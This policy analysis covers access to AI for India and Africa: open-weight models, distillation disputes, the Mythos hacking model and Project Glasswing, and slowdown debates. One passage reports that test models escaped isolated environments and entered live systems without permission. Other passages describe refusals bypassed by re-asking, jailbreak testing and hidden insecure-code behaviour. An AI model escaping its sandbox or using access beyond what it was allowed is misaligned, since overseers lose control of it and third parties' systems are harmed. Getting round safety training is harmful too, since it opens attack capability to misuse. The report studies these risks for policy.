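Rounding a model's weights can make it less accurate, and the loss may be greater in the languages that matter most to India. Kelly Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* that rounding did the most damage in languages with non-Latin scripts. Automatic tests also missed much of the damage. In Japanese, they showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human judges reported a 16% drop on realistic requests. A health service that plans to run a 4-bit model in Hindi or Amharic should therefore have native speakers check that version.

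Artificial Analysis gives each model a score based on nine tests. The table combines some of those scores with the memory each model would need at 4 bits.

| Model | Developer's home | Score | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Fewest 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | 35 | 774 billion | 387 GB | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 |
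| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 31 | 594 billion | 297 GB | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 20 | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | United States | 14 | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |

The chip counts allow for little or no working memory, so a real service would need more chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, which saves a lot of calculation, but all of them must still be held in memory because the next token may need a different set.

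In practice, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need three eight-chip servers. At IndiaAI's fully subsidised price of ₹92 an hour per chip, 24 H100s would cost about ₹19 million ($222,000) a year, which is affordable for a national health service but not for a village clinic. The 12 H100s in Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer could hold any model in the table except Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The smallest model, Qwen3.8 27B, is the most practical for many of the uses discussed in New Delhi. It would fit on an Nvidia L4, which has 24 GB of memory. India's pool already includes L4s, but a public service could not rely on them unless the seven-day cap on leases were lifted.

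### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months on most recent measurements. Evaluators usually calculate the lag from the date when closed models first reached the same level.

| Evaluator | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
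| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The figure for DeepSeek comes from CAISI (2026), and the other figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's findings.

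The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since their questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Training on leaked questions may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests measure different skills and models may be close to the maximum score on the science test.

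A six-month lag makes little difference to a court that wants transcripts or a farmer who wants advice about a pest, but it matters more to a company that competes with the leading developers. If the leading models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability.

### Use in India and Africa

The available figures show that Chinese open-weight models are popular worldwide, but they don't show where people use them. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads. Neither figure counts users, because a computer system may download the same file thousands of times.

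For India and Africa, the best evidence comes from individual projects. Sarvam AI built an early model, Sarvam-M, on open weights from the French company Mistral, then trained its own larger models on subsidised chips. In January 2025, Ashwini Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. In Uganda, the nonprofit Sunbird AI adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 into Sunflower, a pair of models for Ugandan languages. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health adapted Meta's Llama to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili.

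Singapore has a government-backed programme that builds on other developers' weights. Its Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 model adapts Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages, so Singapore could spend its money on the languages that needed more work. India could similarly adapt an open model using the recordings and translations it has collected through Bhashini.

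Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The estimate mostly measures use of a free chatbot that DeepSeek runs itself, though it is often cited as evidence for open weights. Users of that chatbot have no protection if their access is cut off, and their questions go to a Chinese company.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

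The four highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's list are Chinese. A country that adopts them relies less on American companies but depends on Chinese companies for the next version.

Nobody can withdraw weights after a user has downloaded them, so dependence on Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, is quite different from dependence on a closed service. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to stop releasing models, every existing copy would keep working but would slowly go out of date. The copies would lack information about new laws or medicines unless users supplied it, and they would fall further behind newer models.

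A downloaded copy also keeps whatever its developer trained into it. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. Users who know to look for such bias can reduce it by fine-tuning. A hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances, would be much harder to find, and no one can yet rule it out by inspecting a model's weights. American models carry the same risk in principle.

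Moonshot's reasons for releasing weights are partly commercial. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had run short of computing power. Releasing the weights let companies with more chips offer the model and spread it further. A developer with enough chips of its own would have less reason to release weights. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen3-Max, according to Epoch AI's data.

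If Chinese releases stop, alternatives include Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which scores only slightly below GLM-5.3, and models from Europe's Mistral. Neither company's models come close to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inkling is also not fully independent of China. According to Wu, Thinking Machines based the design of the first Inkling mainly on DeepSeek's V3 and used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its training examples.

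### Distillation and the supply of new models

Two American policies could slow Chinese releases. One is a campaign against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. It is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

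The dispute over distillation escalated in July 2026, when Moonshot was accused of extracting abilities from American models and using restricted Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3 (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Outside researchers replied that the accusers had shown no evidence of distillation, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

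On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

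Events in November suggest that distillation is an important factor. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Z.ai, the developer of GLM, has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. If they are right, the developers valued the outputs of American models enough to delay a release or switch to other American models. This does not mean that distillation explains everything, since Harvey and others have found Chinese models worth building on for their own merits.

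The other policy is the American licensing rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also push Z.ai's delayed model into 2027.

Less frequent releases could affect users more than it seems. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the frontier at release. Just before its replacement arrives, it would be ten months behind if releases are six months apart, and sixteen months behind if they are twelve months apart. Other developers would fill some of the gap, unless the same rules slowed them too.

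The US government therefore has two aims that conflict in poorer countries. It wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models and using American chips, but those companies supply most of the best weights that an Indian startup can download. The conflict would be smaller if American developers released the weights of models as strong as Moonshot's Kimi. Until they do, each successful measure against Moonshot will slightly reduce the quality of the free models available.

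### The safety case against release

The International AI Safety Report, an expert panel's assessment that Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi, says open weights bring large benefits, especially to people with few resources. Its 2026 edition also describes three problems: developers cannot take back weights they have released, users can remove safeguards more easily, and people can run the model where no one monitors it.

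UK AISI makes the same case in more detail. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer cannot fix the copies already in use.

Monitoring can allow the developer of a closed model to interrupt misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic's safeguards had failed to prevent the attack, but the company detected it, closed the accounts and warned the targets. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no accounts to close.

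Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because someone who has the weights can reverse the training. Official tests suggest few people would need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused to develop a working attack on a software flaw. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

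The newest official test of a leading open-weight model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August. In one part, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got through 17 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, those models gained full control of a target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

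Both supporters and opponents of open release can cite these results. The strongest attack tools are still closed, but an open-weight model can already break into a small, badly defended network once it has a foothold. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run bank would be harder to attack, but many hospitals and local governments in poorer countries have weaker protection.

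### Replies to the safety case

Modi's argument that openness makes AI safer applies only partly to model weights. It comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code, find a mistake and publish a correction. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, and releasing a corrected model does not replace the old copies. But researchers need weights for some safety research, and UK AISI uses them in its own safety work.

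Another reply is that defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, too fast for a hospital to adapt. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities at all.

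Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, at least for now. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders have to update every computer because an attacker needs only one such success. Delangue's argument works better for large software companies, which can find and fix flaws before they publish anything.

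The lag between the release of a closed model and an open-weight equivalent gives some protection. UK AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare with the stronger model. This helps little in countries whose defenders cannot use the closed model because it is too expensive or the developer has restricted access.

Supporters can also point out that the largest models are difficult to run. Someone who wants to misuse Kimi K3.1 Pro privately needs at least 18 high-end chips, and most people will use a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. These obstacles would stop many amateurs but few well-funded criminals, and they weaken over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer GPU matched the frontier within a year.

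A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The method is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of what it needs to exploit them.

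Few rules cover open-weight releases. The White House's voluntary framework for checking some frontier models for hacking risks excludes open models, according to The Next Web. Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which made the four leading models in the table, are not among the developers named as signatories of the New Delhi commitments. Any agreement without them would do little about the weights most likely to cause concern.

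The strongest reason to treat models differently by size is that many of the benefits come from modest models, while the most serious risks come from the largest. Translation, court transcription and farming advice mostly need only modest models, some of which already fit on one chip. Few schools or clinics could run the largest models. Governments could therefore support the open release of small and medium-sized models, while asking developers to test the largest ones with outside evaluators before release, leaving enough time to act on the results.

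India could also use a government site such as AIKosh to host copies of a few good models whose weights are already public, sized for the chips that Indian and African users have. It could publish their licences in plain language, along with test results for the rounded versions in each major language. The tests should cover refusals as well as accuracy. MAITRI could then give every participating country the same files, and running them would take no GPU time from anyone in India.

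## Is wide access to AI a safety question? The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Less than two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to most customers. The model is unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic feared what criminals or hostile states could do with it. Wider access to such a model could bring more attackers as well as benefits, whereas the working group on AI resources had treated wider access as plainly good.

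### A model for selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a plan for the partners to find and repair flaws in their own code before anyone else had a model as capable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

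The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Developers have fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws.

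By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners were now limited by how fast they could check the findings, tell the developers and get the repairs installed, rather than by how fast they could find flaws.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check users' requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

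The safeguards held up fairly well in testing. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock most of the blocked abilities, and didn't find one. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic concedes that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks.

This is a good compromise for most of the uses discussed in New Delhi, because a ministry that wants help with software or documents gets nearly the full model. It is worse for medical research, because the weaker model initially answered most biology and chemistry questions. To use the full model for these, a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi would have had to join a programme that Anthropic planned to open to a small number of researchers.

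### How large the leap was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as dangerously capable, so the outside assessment matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed.

Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

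The evidence on whether Mythos Preview finds flaws better than earlier tools is mixed. At 21 organisations, published serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than older tools.

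This weakens the idea that organisations outside Glasswing were helpless in April. An Indian bank could have started scanning its code with models already on sale. But it lacked a model that raised fewer false alarms and could prove which flaws were dangerous. Such a model saves skilled staff time, so it probably matters most in countries with few of them.

### Who got access, and when

ThePrint reported that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was in the first group. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting with bank heads, the electronics ministry opened talks with Anthropic, and the national cybersecurity agency issued an advisory. The OECD's *Indian Banks Boost Cybersecurity Amid Threats from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that public-sector banks increased their security spending. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, asked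 to join Glasswing, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

By the end of April the government was also talking to American officials. It wanted access that did not favour particular companies, according to *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), the study site Vision IAS's summary of an Economic Times report. Meanwhile it told its cyber agencies and the financial sector to secure critical systems such as power grids and telecom networks.

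British banks had a much shorter wait. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said they would have the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). India was included eight weeks after the launch, on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before it could start.

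Anthropic refused to name the countries. The Financial Times listed fourteen, and the Australian trade site IDM repeated the list. Thirteen are rich (eight in Europe, plus Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan and South Korea), and the fourteenth is India.

 

The list is missing at least two countries, one of them presumably the United States, because Anthropic spoke of more than 15. It includes no African or Latin American country, and no government in either region appears to have announced access. Egypt and Kenya, India's co-chairs in the working group on AI resources, are therefore absent.

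The Indian entities given access to Mythos included government agencies and private companies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The Free Press Journal adds that nobody had disclosed their names. Vajiram & Ravi's *Project Glasswing*, a weak source from an exam-coaching company, lists three government bodies that had access or expected it: the cybercrime coordination centre, the computer emergency team CERT-In, and the centre that protects critical infrastructure.

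Access widened later in the year. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through other companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of free credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber agency. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that security professionals have been able to apply for since October. An African bank, for example, can now seek access without waiting for Anthropic to pick it, though it must still qualify and pay.

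### The American order of June

Such access could be insecure. On 12 June, ten days after India joined Glasswing, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Other models stayed available, so Indian organisations could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview.

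The order gave no detailed reason. Anthropic believed officials had seen a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other models on the market could do the same and that defenders did so every day. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. DW reported that OpenAI had meanwhile received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

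While the order was still in force, S. Krishnan, the top official in India's electronics ministry, was in Washington asking for protection against "abrupt" cutoffs. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that the Americans gave assurances that trusted partners would have consistent access. Anthropic had considered India one of those partners when the order arrived.

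In India, the order strengthened calls for home-grown models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a proposed fund of ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Others wanted to adopt open-source and Chinese models. Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Sons chairman N. Chandrasekaran thought India should focus on applications, according to Outlook Business.

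Even the proposed fund would be less than 1% of what Michael Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. It could pay for good Indian models, but probably not for one that matched Mythos. Downloaded weights would protect against another cutoff sooner, but the model would be weaker.

### Limiting the number of attackers

People who want to restrict models like Mythos borrow their reasoning from nuclear non-proliferation. Serious hacking used to require rare skills, which kept the number of capable attackers low. A model that supplies those skills removes that limit, and everyone who gets it without safeguards becomes a possible attacker. Anthropic used this argument to justify both the April restriction and Fable's block on distillation, since a competitor could use distillation to reproduce the model's abilities and release them without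 safeguards.

Epoch AI's assessment is the best independent evidence for this view. It concludes that if these abilities were widely available, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Real attacks also provide evidence. Anthropic's latest threat report found that attackers using AI could work faster and attack more targets with fewer skilled people, according to MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer.

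However, restriction only delays the spread of such models. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable ones within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. The June order also shows that a blunt restriction can fit the problem badly, because it took a repair tool away from foreign defenders over an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

### The danger of concentration

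The opposite argument is that keeping powerful AI in a few hands endangers everyone else. India's issue note for the working group listed "reducing systemic risks due to concentration" as a benefit of wider access. The Government of India did not say which risks it meant. The phrase comes between remarks about diversifying innovation and making supply chains more resilient, so it probably refers to dependence on a few suppliers rather than to hacking.

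The events of 2026 made the phrase look better than its drafters could have expected. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) describes how two American companies were deciding which organisations could defend themselves with the best tools. Organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months when a single government order withdrew the newest models from everyone.

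Concentration also leaves outsiders exposed to accidents at the companies themselves. MK writes that in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. A list of approved customers would not have prevented these three incidents, because no customer was involved.

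Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued in September that AI "can't be controlled by a handful", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* (2026). Microsoft was one of the eleven companies that got Mythos Preview on the first day.

This argument lacks a reason to think that unrestricted access would protect the excluded. If everyone got the model, a small country's hospitals would immediately face more attackers, and they would be among the slowest to repair their systems. The evidence supports giving the excluded access to defensive tools and a say in who else gets those tools, which is a narrower demand than releasing everything.

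### Giving defenders a head start

A middle position is to give everyone access to a model's ordinary abilities but give defenders access to the dangerous ones first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme and urges governments to treat AI hacking as a national security risk.

The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that a head start can be useful, and the benefits reach well beyond Glasswing's members. When developers repair Linux, a Kenyan hospital that runs it gets the repair free. But the hospital has to install it, and attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. Glasswing also doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a state government's payroll system, unless someone there has access to the model.

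So the choice of defenders matters a great deal. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such organisations is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with limited capacity, but it works against small countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that blacked out the whole country would fall short of that figure. A fairer programme would reserve places for the national cyber agency of every country that met the security requirements, whatever its population.

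Anthropic also wrote in April that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. A company can hold that view and still treat an Indian or Egyptian hospital fairly, but governments outside the alliance have reason to want someone else to choose who gets access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over this kind of work, and it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need access to such tools.

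### An illustrative model of exposure

A small model shows when a delay in access does harm. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose a country's defenders wait A months for a new model and then need P months to find and repair their flaws. An equally capable open-weight model, which attackers can use freely, appears after L months. Defenders can use that one too, so they never wait longer than L. The country is exposed from month L until its repairs are finished:

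months exposed = max(0, min(A, L) + P − L)

With P set at four months, the results are as follows.

| Wait for access (A) | L = 8 | L = 5 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 months | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Never | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A country can wait L − P months for access without harm. If L is eight, a four-month wait does no harm, and each further month of waiting, until the open-weight model arrives, adds a month of exposure. If L is three, even a country with immediate access is exposed for a month.

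India waited about two months for Mythos Preview. In recent measurements, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, though the gap could be longer for Mythos Preview because of its unusual lead. With the hypothetical four-month preparation time, India's delay would have left it exposed for zero to two months. A country that never got access would be exposed for the full four months.

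Preparation time, P, deserves at least as much attention as access. If a country needs ten months to repair its systems and L is eight months, it is exposed for two months even if it gets access on the first day, and for ten months if it gets none. Many poorer countries probably need longer because they have fewer security engineers and more old software. Shortening P also helps countries that no company has chosen for access, and their governments can work on it without asking the US government or Anthropic.

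The model leaves out a lot:

- It counts months, not attackers or damage. One month of attacks on a power grid may be worse than six on a tourist office.
- Attackers may not have to wait for open weights. They could steal a closed model, trick its safeguards or use a competitor's.
- Preparation never really finishes, since the next model will find new flaws.
- A country without access still benefits from other people's repairs, so its true preparation time may be shorter.
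- Defenders may not have the chips to run the open-weight model when it appears.

It also treats A and L as independent, and the argument over proliferation is largely about whether they are. Giving many more organisations access could shorten L, because there would be more chances to steal or distil the model. Suppose that a restricted release keeps L at eight months, so that a favoured country is exposed for zero months and one that waits six months for access is exposed for two. If giving everyone immediate access cuts L to three months, both countries are exposed for one month. That is a month more than before for the favoured country and a month less for the other, so their governments could want different policies even if they agreed on every fact.

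The other country gains only if L is more than two months. Publishing the weights on the first day would make L zero and expose both countries for four months. A country shut out of Glasswing should therefore want supervised access to such a model much more than the weights themselves.

### Chips, datasets and language tools

Most of what the New Delhi working group wanted to share raises much less concern than Mythos. Radio recordings in Gujarati or a table of crop yields would not help a hacker. Some datasets need care, such as medical records, or biological data that could help someone make a dangerous virus. AIKosh does not actively screen what contributors upload, so India would need to check for these few kinds of data before sharing the site's contents more widely.

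Language tools can do harm in other ways. A government that can transcribe Marathi court testimony can also transcribe phone calls, and recordings of thousands of voices could help fraudsters imitate people. But a country can address these harms with laws on surveillance and fraud, and the tools don't let one person attack hospitals around the world. Better language data can also make models safer, because developers need it to test whether models refuse harmful requests in smaller languages.

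Chips are harder to classify, since they run whatever the user loads. The 5,000 GPU-hours available through IndiaAI's faster route would run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, on 24 H100s for almost nine days. An attacker with money could rent the same chips from many other companies, so closing the route would achieve little. The sensible precaution is for providers to identify their customers and keep records, which American rules on Chinese customers already push them to do.

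The owner of a shared chip can also withdraw access to it, which is not possible once a model has been published. If a user of a MAITRI data centre starts attacking a bank, the operator can cut that user off the same day. The safety case against sharing is therefore strong only for the most capable models, and mainly for releases that nobody can reverse. In its issue note, however, India asks for broader access to "foundation models" without distinguishing a translation model from one that can break into a network.

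### Oxford's proposals for safe adoption

Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tried to combine wide access with protection against misuse in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which came out of a workshop with experts from rich and poor countries. "Global Majority" means roughly what the summit called the Global South. The paper warns that concentrated computing power and decision-making could create "deep instability", because poorer countries would be shut out of the benefits but still exposed to the harms.

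One of its four proposals is a public infrastructure for AI, modelled on India's payment system, with models that run on modest hardware, datasets in many languages, and interfaces that countries can adapt. India's PARAM supercomputers could serve as the first hub, offering computing credits and training to partner countries. The researchers wanted the summit declaration to commit its signatories to open-weight models and responsible licensing, but the final text commits them to neither.

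Another is a review, led by experts from poorer countries, of how AI affects those countries after release. It would cover useful applications and harms that international reports tend to neglect, such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of people who label data. The tests of Mythos Preview measured what the model could do to software, but none estimated how long an Indian district hospital or a Kenyan power company would take to repair its systems. A review could collect that information and replace the invented value of P in the exposure model with a measured one.

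The researchers also suggest borrowing from medicine, where pooled patents and cheaper licences for poor countries helped spread life-saving drugs. Under a similar arrangement, a developer could keep its model closed and sell it on easier terms to a health ministry in Malawi. This suits dangerous models better than open weights do, because the developer could still monitor use and withdraw access. But that control would also leave the ministry exposed to another order like the one in June, so the licence would need a guarantee of continued service from both the developer and its government.

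Finally, the paper recommends coalitions of countries that share a need, such as computing power or skilled staff, instead of North and South blocs. It lists AI safety pilot projects among the coalitions' possible tasks. Countries outside Glasswing that lack enough security engineers individually could use such a coalition to pool the ones they have and apply for access together.

The paper recommends openness with safeguards throughout, but gives little detail on which safeguards would work on weights that anyone can download. Criminals will ignore a licence that forbids hacking, for example. This hardly matters for the modest models that the researchers want to prioritise.

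### India and the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the debate moved from who should have the strongest models to whether companies should build them so quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown to give researchers time to understand the risks. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to MK.

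India was hosting the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies at about the same time. In their declaration, the leaders asked for access to AI, safety, security and cooperation, particularly for the Global South, but proposed no restraint on frontier development. The MK article considers this a missed opportunity and argues that India should support a temporary pause that outsiders can verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed levels of ability that trigger more testing or a halt. It adds that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead.

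Other Indian commentators also wanted the government to act. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) called for legislation on AI safety, and Business Standard's *Ahimsa [non-violence] against extinction* (2026) argued that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". But analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that because India is not building frontier models, its more immediate concern is spreading AI through the economy and managing the consequences.

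The government's actions fit that second view. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper that would put safety first, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He named deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings, as a main subject, and stressed training so that AI leaves nobody behind. This is a clear change from February, when India's summit declaration avoided the word "safety" and, as Singh and colleagues put it, turned to "secure and trusted AI". But the change concerns how people in India use AI, and the government does not appear to have taken a public position on whether American and Chinese companies should slow down.

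India has good reasons to hesitate over a slowdown. It has just spent two years arguing for more access, and a badly designed slowdown could preserve the current ranking of countries or give Washington another reason to restrict exports. But a slowdown could also help India more than it helps the leaders. Indian banks and agencies would have more time to finish repairing their systems before the next model like Mythos appeared, and Indian developers would be trying to catch up with competitors who were advancing more slowly.

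The effect of a pause would depend largely on who took part. If American companies paused and the developers of open-weight models did not, defenders would stop getting better tools while attackers' free tools kept improving. India has working relations with both the United States and China, and could reasonably make its support conditional on developers from both countries joining and on early access for the cyber agencies of countries without frontier developers.
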